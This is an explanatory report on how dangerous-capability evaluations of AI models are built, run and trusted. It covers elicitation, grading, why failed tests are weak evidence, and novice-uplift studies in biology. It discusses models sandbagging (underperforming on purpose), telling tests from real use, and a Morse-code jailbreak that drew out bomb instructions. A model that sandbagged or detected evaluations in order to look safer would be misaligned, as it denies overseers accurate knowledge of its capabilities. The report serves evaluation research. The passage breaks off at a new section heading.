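# What expertise government evaluators need to trust dangerous-capability results

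## How a dangerous-capability test is made and who does each step

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. AI companies and governments run these tests mainly on hacking, biology and chemistry, often before a model's release. The UK government tests models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US government tests them through a Commerce Department center that opened as the US AI Safety Institute, was later renamed CAISI and became CAISSI in 2026.

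Real decisions depend on the results. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes risk thresholds, often set in terms of test results, that require a specific response once a model crosses them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report adds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

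Making a dangerous-capability test takes several skills, and one person rarely has them all. A domain expert works professionally in the field under test, for example as a virologist, a chemist or a penetration tester (someone organizations pay to break into their own systems). An elicitation specialist works on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A measurement specialist designs the test so that its scores can support a conclusion, much as a statistician does for a drug trial. A generalist evaluator has training in software, AI or policy but not in the field under test.

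### Six steps, with a harmless example

A harmless, invented example is a sixty-question test of whether a model can troubleshoot failed laboratory procedures. In one question, a student wants to copy a stretch of yeast DNA by PCR, a routine method that heats and cools a sample in cycles. Primers, short pieces of DNA, stick to the sample and mark where copying starts. If the copying works, a bright band appears on a gel, but the student's gel is blank. The model has to read the student's protocol and say what went wrong. The mistake is that the protocol sets the sticking step at 72°C, far too hot for primers that hold at about 55°C.

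| Step | Domain expert | Elicitation specialist | Measurement specialist | Generalist | Error if a skill is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Describe the threat | Names the stage where an attacker would get stuck | States what skill and budget the attacker could bring to the model | Turns a worry into one defined capability | Gathers accounts from security agencies, records decisions | Without a biologist, the test covers a stage that never stopped anyone |
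| 2. Write tasks and answers | Plants realistic faults, lists every acceptable answer | Checks that the format suits the model | Sets the number and difficulty of questions | Builds the files, looks for copies online | Without a biologist, good answers count as wrong |
| 3. Set up the model | Says what references and software a working biologist would use | Tunes prompts, tools and budget | Keeps tuning questions apart from final ones | Installs and documents standard software | Without elicitation skill, the score comes out too low; without measurement skill, it may come out too high |
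| 4. Run it | Spots odd laboratory reasoning in the records | Recognizes stalls that another set-up would cure | Decides how many repeats to run | Runs, logs and debugs | Without good engineering, a broken tool looks like a weak model |
| 5. Score it | Grades a sample, rules on unusual answers | Separates formatting failures from wrong answers | Checks agreement between graders, works out uncertainty | Operates the grading software | Without a biologist, fluent nonsense earns marks |
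| 6. Judge the risk | Says what would still stop a person at the bench | Estimates what a better-resourced user could add | States how strong a conclusion the numbers allow | Connects the result to the policy threshold | Without a biologist, a test score passes for a real-world danger |

Real teams blur these columns, and one person may fill two of them.

The first step is to describe the threat, because that determines what a good or bad score would mean. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say testers should name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capability that matters. The attacker in their example report is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so an AI that gave PhD-level advice on it would be a concern. This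 is why testers measure troubleshooting. A generalist working alone might well test textbook facts instead, which the group could already look up.

The threat also determines how much help the model should get. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that testers write down in advance how the test set-up relates to the attacker. If the imagined attacker already knows how to do some parts of a task, testers can complete those parts for the model. Otherwise, failing an easy step could hide the model's ability to do a hard one.

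Next someone writes the questions and the answer key, meaning the answers or scoring rubric that the test treats as correct. This is hard because a question can have several defensible answers. If a question mentions only a blank gel, the cause could be a bad sample, a dead enzyme or the wrong temperature, and a writer who has never run a PCR may list just one. A biologist would add to the question that a control reaction with other primers worked in the same run, which rules out most of the other explanations. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test that OpenAI built in much this way. Experts submitted over 100 protocols and wrote questions by introducing an error into a step and describing the outcome. After a quality check between experts, 52 protocols remained, with three questions each.

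Having experts write the questions doesn't guarantee a sound answer key. For *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) collected 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering. The research groups that wrote the questions reviewed them, and a central team checked them again. After running the models, Ye and colleagues took the 40 questions with the highest and lowest model scores, mixed them together and gave them to experts from other groups. Those experts flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal. The rate across all 380 is probably much lower, since faulty questions tend to have extreme scores. Finding the faulty questions took both measurement expertise, to pick out the suspicious ones, and bioengineering expertise, to recognize what was wrong with them.

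Setting up the model means choosing its instructions, budget and scaffold, which is the software around the model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. For the PCR questions, the scaffold might include a literature search and a calculator for primer temperatures. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by an AISI team, points out that you can't tell from a pass rate alone whether better engineering would let the model solve more tasks. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of the model and what a more skilled or better resourced user could draw out. A wide gap can produce a false negative, where the test misses a capability the model has.

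A team that tunes its prompts on the same questions it uses for the final score will overstate the model's ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies, recommends using two to five questions for first exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. For the sixty PCR questions, that could mean 4, 42 and 14. But if a model answered 7 of the last 14 correctly, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 26 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be of much use. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a measurement specialist would shrink the tuning set or ask the biologist for more questions.

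Running the test is mostly software work, and a good generalist may matter more here than anyone else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to do small trial runs first, run each question several times, and record the model version, the provider and every setting. It also warns that a provider may serve a degraded copy of a model without any obvious sign in the average score.

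Each attempt leaves a transcript, or log, which is the full record of instructions, model messages, tool calls and their outputs. Testing at the AI Security Institute (AISI) produces thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Testers therefore use scanners, which are automated checks (often themselves AI models) that search transcripts for patterns such as refusal or cheating. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking puzzles. In some transcripts, the model declined key steps as too dangerous, so the low score partly reflected unwillingness. More elaborate hacking tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into.

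Scoring is easy when the answer is a number or a letter. It is harder when the answer key reads "lower the temperature to 55°C" and the model recommends trying a range of lower temperatures until a band appears. A biologist would give credit for that, but a literal-minded grader might not. Many tests now use an AI model to grade another model's answers against a rubric. The Network wants testers to check these automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. A generalist can organize the comparison, but McCaslin and colleagues caution that people without enough domain expertise may be unsuitable as graders in technical fields. The measurement specialist then works out how much the score might change on another day or with other questions. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Commerce Department's testing center, analyzed 22 AI models on three benchmarks, using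 statistical models to separate such sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is.

A raw percentage score is a poor guide to risk. On one open-ended test of finding errors in biological protocols, OpenAI's baseline for a strong expert (the 80th percentile) was only 54%, so a score that looks low can match a very good biologist's. McCaslin and colleagues want testers to decide in advance which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. In their example, science undergraduates score 60% on an easy test. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the capability, but a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it, and further testing is needed.

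Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. The PCR questions do not measure it, because no people took part in the test. To measure uplift, testers would have to give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare their work.

### What "trust" covers

If the model gets 20% on the PCR test, an official who asks whether to trust the result could mean any of three things.

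Engineers and careful readers of transcripts can usually tell whether a test ran correctly. The temperature calculator may have crashed, for example, or the grading software may have misread the answers. Such faults are common enough to matter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, that led testers to underestimate one Claude model by 16%.

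A test has construct validity if it measures the capability it is meant to measure. Badly chosen questions give a misleading score even when the test is run flawlessly. If the PCR test were multiple choice, for example, a model might score well by eliminating obviously wrong options, a skill of little use to someone trying to work out why a gel is blank. Judging construct validity takes knowledge of both measurement and PCR.

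Judging whether a capability implies a risk takes a domain expert and usually someone who knows how attackers behave. A model might be excellent at diagnosing problems in written protocols, but a novice using it might still end up with contaminated tubes, or the novice's real obstacle might be something else, such as getting materials. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar series of inferences, from score to capability and from capability to real-world use and safe deployment, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

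### Two positions on who has to be in the room

One view is that AI tools now let generalists run valid tests. Specialists would be needed only once, to write the questions and rubrics, and the software would make their knowledge available to everyone else. A generalist could then run the test on each new model, using an AI model to improve the prompts, scanners to search the transcripts and an automated grader to mark the answers. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* partly supports this view. It recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but concedes that they cannot meet every objective. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* makes a related case for AI tools that help testers check more transcripts for measurement faults than they could read themselves.

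The opposing view is that specialists remain necessary because stored expertise goes out of date. Once the best models all score near the top of a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and somebody has to write a harder one. The Network's guide for new testers does not cover building tests, interpreting results or expert assessment, so a generalist who followed it fully would still need help from elsewhere. In hacking, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* reports that quick automated tests often fail to show the most a model can do, and that teams combining cyber and AI experts better simulate a sophisticated attacker. An automated grader may also share the blind spots of the model it grades, and a generalist who relies on the grader has no independent way to notice them.

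These disagreements are largely empirical. A direct trial would be to give the same model to two teams, one of specialists and one of generalists with AI tools, and compare their scores and the faults they found. It would help to plant some faults beforehand, such as a wrong answer in the answer key, a broken tool, or a refusal that looks like inability. The case for generalists would be stronger if the two teams reached similar scores and caught similar faults, and if automated graders agreed with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, including on unusual answers. It would be weaker if specialists drew much more capability out of the same model, or if they kept finding errors that the generalists and their tools had missed. The answer could also differ by step, since generalists might be able to run a test long before they can handle its answer key.

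Any trial that compares a model with human experts has to define who counts as an expert, and there is no consensus on that. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks framed as coding problems, used biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience as its human comparison group. Several of them still made coding errors, so their scores partly reflected their skill in Python.

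## Why a failed test is weak evidence that a capability is absent

If a model answers almost none of the sixty PCR questions correctly, an official would like to conclude that it can't troubleshoot laboratory work. AI companies often want to draw similar conclusions. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, and the usual evidence for it is a failed test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists inability arguments among the typical grounds for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at the time relied on inability arguments more than on any other kind.

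### The lower-bound argument

The case against reading failure as absence runs as follows:

1. A model that completes a task in a test can do that task.
2. Performance depends on the set-up (prompts, tools, budget, scaffold) as well as on the model.
3. Testers try only a few of the possible set-ups, and they can't tell whether they have found the best one.
4. So a failure shows only that these set-ups did not bring the capability out, and a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

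*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues at length that a failed test is weak evidence that a capability is absent. It also cautions against reading too much into successes. A model that answers 60% of a question set correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but that score may not carry over to real-world tasks, which don't come from a question set.

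Results on one hacking benchmark show how much the set-up matters. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several.

A more recent case comes from CORE-Bench, a harmless test that asks AI agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A Princeton team runs it as part of a public leaderboard. The team's results page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42% with the team's own scaffold. Its page for *Claude Code*, a scaffold made by Anthropic, lists 78% for the same model at about half the cost. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had pointed out the difference, and correcting a few grading errors by hand raised the score further. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team says it spent three days validating his results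 and then declared the benchmark solved. This team evaluates AI agents for a living and still under-elicited the model.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simple model of how far testers' estimates are likely to fall below an AI's true capability. It places dangers on a single scale of severity and assumes that testers report the most severe level they catch the AI reaching, and never a level beyond its ability. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r, and the AI is a distance d past some danger threshold, the chance that testers notice is 1 − e^(−rd). With r = 1, they notice an AI one unit past the threshold 63% of the time. With r = 0.5, they notice it 39% of the time, and the average shortfall in their estimate doubles from one unit to two. Bova and colleagues concede that real sensitivities are hard to estimate.

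### How much a failure should change your mind

A failed test is still evidence that a model lacks a capability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test misses the capability in models that have it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that a model without it always fails the test. Out of 100 such models, 30 would have the capability and 70 would not. If the test misses a real capability half the time, 15 of the 30 fail, along with all 70 of the others. So 85 models fail, and 15 of those (about 18%) have the capability. If the test misses one time in ten, 73 models fail and 3 of them (about 4%) have it. In general, if the prior chance is p and the miss rate is m, the chance that a model that fails has the capability is pm / (pm + 1 − p).

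The prior probability that the model has the capability also matters, and it rises as models improve. If it were 70%, a failure on the better test would still leave a 19% chance that the model has the capability.

The example assumes that incapable models never pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why that assumption matters, using harmful outputs instead of capabilities. If capable models pass a test 90% of the time and incapable models pass it 85% of the time, perhaps because they can guess or because the grader is lenient, a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable only from 30% to 22%. The test therefore has to distinguish capable models from incapable ones, as well as be one that capable models usually pass.

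To find the miss rate, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a model that definitely has the capability and count how often the model shows it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the rate. A few control runs also leave the rate uncertain. Even if the reference model showed the capability in all ten of ten independent runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a failed test in the running example would leave a 10% chance that the capability is present. The control can also mislead if the model under test recognizes that it is being tested and the reference model did not.

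A failure also means more when the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers they worry about. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, what matters is how much of a model's potential a person could bring out, not its full potential. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further on the task. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. The advantage mostly disappears if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company publishes them.

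### Ten runs of one set-up

Repeating a poor test does not necessarily fix it, because the runs may not be independent. If runs of the test that misses half the time were independent, a capable model would fail ten in a row only once in 1,024 times. Ten failures would then lower the 30% probability that the model has the capability to about 0.04%.

But suppose the test misses half the time because half of all capable models need a tool that the set-up lacks. Those models fail every run, and the other capable models pass on the first. The chance that the tested model is capable is then 18% after ten failures, the same as after one.

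Most real tests fall between these extremes. A rough statistical correction counts n runs as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between runs. Ten runs count as about five if ρ is 0.1, and as fewer than two if ρ is 0.5. Kaur applies this correction to prompts that share a template, and is stricter about interactive testing. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Even counting that as a second trial may be too generous when the fault is in the set-up, because a new seed doesn't fix a broken tool. A different team with a different scaffold would be a much better second test.

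### What causes the misses, and who can catch them

| Cause | How a capable model ends up failing | Who is best placed to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak prompts or scaffold | It lacks the instructions or structure to work through the task | Elicitation specialist |
| Broken tools | A crash or a wrong setting stops it partway | Generalist with good engineering skills |
| Refusals | It declines, and the grader records a wrong answer | Generalist for open refusals, elicitation specialist for getting past them |
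| Small budget | It runs out of time or attempts | Elicitation specialist, with a measurement specialist to check whether scores are still rising |
| Wrong answer key | It gives a good answer that the key doesn't allow | Domain expert |
| Sandbagging | It underperforms on purpose | Nobody reliably |

The domain expert has the leading role in only one row of the table. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and cites research in which it improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The institute's checklist includes choosing a baseline, running a pilot, fixing gross failures and working through the prompting techniques that might help. A virologist has no particular reason to know any of this. The two skills do overlap, though. The institute notes that attackers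 differ in whether they know enough about a field to write effective prompts and judge the outputs. Testers differ in the same way, and one who can't see that a model's first protocol is wrong won't ask it to try again.

AISI has found refusals in its own transcripts. A model that refuses to share hazardous facts may still know them, so *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge and refusal separately. A refusal hides a real danger only if an attacker could get around it, which is sometimes easy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. A test in plain English would presumably have recorded a refusal.

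A test with few attempts is most likely to miss a capability when success is rare. Kaur calculates that if an output appears once in 1,000 independent attempts, a test of 520 attempts will miss it 59% of the time, while a patient attacker can keep trying beyond 520.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because a better test set-up may not fix it. Some researchers have proposed training a model on the task until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where people already have examples of good work to train on. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves more generally that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator who sees only its answers can tell the two apart. If the imitation is imperfect, a more discerning evaluator can help, even where more effort on prompting doesn't. The proof does not show whether a real model could carry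 out such an imitation.

Mahran's reasoning also applies to models that aren't hiding anything. A grader who can't tell an expert's answer from a merely competent one can't certify that a model has reached expert level. On the PCR test, a generalist working alone would often be unable to tell the two apart.

### The Frontier Lag audit

If elicitation is a separate skill, you might expect doctors and lawyers to test models badly and then report that AI can't do things it can. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) offer data in *Frontier Lag* that seem to bear on this. They searched OpenAlex, an index of research papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of 112,303 records, they kept 18,574 that reported a quantitative test of a named model, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used an AI model to extract from each title and abstract which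 models the researchers had tested and what they concluded, then checked its output against 231 papers they had coded by hand.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured each paper's distance from the frontier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap depends heavily on assumptions about dates, because only 18% of the papers with readable full text state when the tests took place. For the others, they assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that state a usable date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

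Reporting was also poor. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% stated in the full text whether it was on, and 2% did so in the abstract. Of all abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

This does not show that domain knowledge without elicitation skill leads to understated results.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows whether a newer model or a better set-up would have changed the results. They recorded whether researchers reported their settings, but did not measure the researchers' expertise, such as how well they wrote prompts. Choosing an old model need not reflect a lack of skill, since cost, access and slow publication could all produce the same gap.

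One of Gringras and Salahshoor's analyses addresses more directly whether weak models were behind the pessimistic findings. If they were, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further from the frontier than other papers did. Those papers instead tested models 0.29 points closer to it, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero (the 95% interval lies between 0.79 points closer and 0.20 points further away). This null result isn't decisive either, because the labels for positive and negative conclusions fell short of the audit's own reliability standard.

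The audit also includes an illustration in which nine successive downgrades lower a coding score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model. The Naptime and CORE-Bench cases are much better evidence about elicitation because the model stayed the same. The audit supports the more modest warning that an official who reads that "AI" failed at some task is often reading about an outdated model with unknown settings.

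### Overestimates

Testers can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A knowledge test will do this if the model would refuse to share what it knows, and automated graders can do it too. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade 225 attempts to get harmful content out of Claude Sonnet 4, and it scored 40% of them as successes. One of the researchers then read those responses and found nothing that an attacker could act on. One person reading each response once may have missed something, but the gap between the two results is large.

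Overestimates can be expensive. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a way around the safeguards that amounted to asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the directive on June 30, after CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them very strong. The account of the trigger comes from Anthropic, which lost business, so this isn't a proven false alarm. Riegler and colleagues see it as a dispute about measurement, with no agreed way to work out how much the finding added to what other models could already do.

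False alarms also damage a testing institute's credibility, which it may need for the next warning. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### How much expertise is worth buying

Kaur gives a rule for weighing the harm of releasing a dangerous model against the harm of a needless delay. If the first harm is L times as large as the second, an official should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than 1 to L.

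In the running example, if the model fails the test that misses half the time, the odds that it has the capability are 15 to 70. Releasing it then makes sense only if a missed danger is less than about 5 times as bad as a needless restriction. If the model fails the test that misses one time in ten, the odds are 3 to 70, and release makes sense if a missed danger is less than about 23 times as bad. An official who considers a missed danger 100 times as bad would restrict the model after either failure, and would need a test that misses only about 2% of the time before releasing it.

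You can use this to work out what a better test is worth. Suppose a needless restriction costs £10 million and the official always takes the cheaper option after a model fails the test. The table shows the expected cost of wrong decisions per model.

| Cost of a missed danger | Test misses 1 in 2 | Test misses 1 in 10 | Test misses 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £10 million | £1.5 million | £0.3 million | £0.03 million |
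| £50 million | £7 million | £1.5 million | £0.15 million |
| £100 million | £7 million | £3 million | £0.3 million |
| £1 billion | £7 million | £7 million | £3 million |

If a missed danger costs £100 million, specialists who cut the miss rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 are worth up to £4 million per model. If it costs £1 billion, the same improvement is worth nothing, because the official would restrict the model either way. Only a test that misses about 1 in 100 would change that decision. Higher stakes may therefore call for far better testing, or for restricting the model without waiting for a result, because somewhat better testing isn't always worth paying for.

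The table's figures are invented, and the harms that worry governments most are hard to price. The table also ignores false alarms, which good specialists would reduce as well. Still, it shows why an institute should ask whether extra expertise could change a decision before paying for it.

A safety margin is an easier substitute for some of that expertise. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include one, which means acting before a model reaches a dangerous level. A margin makes up for some missed capabilities but causes more needless restrictions, so it works best where restrictions have few downsides.

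The money also has to go to people who can fix the cause of the misses. If most misses come from weak scaffolds, hiring a second virologist will barely lower the miss rate. If they come from a faulty answer key, a larger computing budget won't help.

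## Experiments on written biology tasks with novices, experts and models alone

The person writing the prompts may affect how much of a model's ability a test reveals. One way to find out is to give people with different skills the same models and tasks, and also to run the models alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did most of this, though the experts in its comparison had no models.

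The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from non-STEM backgrounds, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, these ten answered multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between two conditions. In one, they could use only the internet and were not allowed AI search summaries. In the other, they could also use a choice of models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and stayed in a single condition. The eight sets of tasks had time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours, and participants did all the work on a computer.

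Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models as without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. These figures are consistent because odds are the ratio of successes to failures. An accuracy of 5% means 1 success for every 19 failures, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang and colleagues also describe the novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate", which slightly overstates the gain, since 17% is about three and a half times 5%.

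Two of the tests are especially close to what government evaluators care about. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical troubleshooting in virology laboratories, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the same skill in work with human pathogens. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one, which is much harder than choosing one option from four. Random guessing on a list of five statements would be right about 3% of the time.

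On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On the human-pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. So people with no training in biology outscored experts when they had models, at least on these questions.

That lead over the experts could be due to chance. Two people worked on each of the 60 virology questions, so each novice score rests on about 60 answers, and the 95% margin of error on 27.7% is roughly 11 percentage points. For the 40 human-pathogen questions, it is about 15 points. Both expert scores fall inside those margins, and the true margins are wider because the answers came from the same ten people. The gain over the internet alone is far too large to be due to chance.

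### What the novices left behind

The more important result for evaluators is that models alone often scored higher than novices using models. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with up to 90 minutes per question and a choice of frontier models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. The researchers had made little effort to raise the models' scores. On the multiple-choice tests, they gave the models each question without worked examples and took the answer.

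The virology test shows a similar gap if one score is taken from another source. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite 43.8% for the leading model in the test's original study. Models have improved since then. Anthropic reports 59% for Claude Mythos 5 on its updated version of the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 models with published weights, including Reflection's own Beam, which scored 61% on the human-pathogen test.

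| Test | Novices with 2025 models | Experts without models | 2025 models alone | A 2026 model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (best) | 59% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |

The test makers revised some questions between releases, so small differences along a row mean little. The human-pathogen row is a partial exception to the pattern, because the novices there matched the average model.

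Part of the reason novices made the models' answers worse seems to be that they second-guessed the models without being able to tell which answer was right. Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of participants with models tried to verify what they were told, and that 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. One participant did outside research after Claude and Gemini disagreed over whether water would work for a particular step, which a virologist would probably have known. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that a user who knows no biology often did best by accepting the models' answers.

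Choice of model probably explains some of the rest. The scores of 49.2% and 60.5% are from the best model on each test, while the novices sent their messages to many models, some of them weaker. I would still count this as an elicitation failure, because an elicitation specialist would have tried several models on sample questions first.

Zhang and colleagues' data do not show which skill the novices were missing. Some participants had already worked on testing models or writing prompts, but the paper does not report their results separately. A biologist inexperienced with models might lose as much of the model's performance as the novices did, or might lose much less by recognizing the right answer when it appeared.

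Participants with models could not tell how well they had done. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Evaluators should likewise put little weight on their own feeling that they have got the best out of a model.

Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, concludes that testing should move from single questions toward interactive tasks with people. Interactive tasks make sense for estimating what today's novices would achieve, but the results favor single questions for finding out what the model can do, because such questions drew better performance from the models than people did. Novices may also learn to defer more to the models, so a score that depends on their current habits could go out of date even if the model stays the same.

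On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 10.7% for the average model alone and 21.1% for the best one. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that people add more on open-ended problems. They may be right, but this test had only 18 questions, each answered by one participant, and a few participants found some of its questions online.

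The other odd result came from a long virology design task, where novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed most of what a model could add. They had also left part of the task out of the instructions to participants. Two of the four models they ran alone refused most or all of the prompts, and these refusals were scored as zero, which lowered the average for models.

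### What the expert scores can't tell you

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question, while novices on the same tests had up to 90. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The extra time alone can't explain the scores of the novices who had models, since the internet-only novices had the same 90 minutes and scored very poorly. But no expert in the study prompted a model, so the study provides no evidence on whether experts elicit more from models than novices do.

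"Novice" is also a loose category here, because it is based on participants' self-reports. One novice who worked on LAB-Bench without models wrote that they had relied on past laboratory experience.

Written tasks also don't test laboratory work. A randomized trial with 153 participants found no significant gain in novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

### Novices' plans and the specialists who graded them

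When novices write a plan instead of answering set questions, a specialist usually has to judge whether it would work.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial of this kind by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants had a little relevant education, typically one college course but no completed degree. One group wrote attack plans with only a search engine, another with a model, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Technical specialists scored the science, and a separate panel scored operational matters such as the chance of getting caught.

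By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction across the domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in the plans only in the radiological domain. An evaluator who had looked only at the quality of the model's instructions would have expected a bigger effect on the plans. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so any improvement in the revised plans could partly come from having another day to think.

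Reflection's trial for Beam is much smaller, and it shows how a company can buy specialist judgement from outside. Twenty people without STEM degrees had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model whose weights are also public. Two outside specialists in influenza research worked with Nemesys Insights to write a rubric with 14 indicators, each with a pass mark and a weight. They left out several key indicators so that the rubric would not be hazardous. A specialist then used the rubric to score the plans.

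The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. These averages are close to meaningless, because eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Even if one in ten Beam users could produce a plan like that, a group of ten would include no one who could 35% of the time.

Reflection acknowledges the small sample, the outlier and the lack of any laboratory check, and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It still concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, which the trial can't support. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not measure uplift. When almost everyone scores zero, a rubric also can't distinguish a useless model from a helpful one whose users don't know what to ask.

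Some evidence suggests the second explanation. Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on the human-pathogen test, 30 points above the experts, yet nine of the ten novices who used it scored no points on the plan. The plan was a much longer and harder task than a test question, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Refusals may also have contributed. On a separate benchmark, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Since Beam's weights are public, a skilled user could try to train the refusals away, but a novice with five hours probably couldn't.

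### PhD biologists with models

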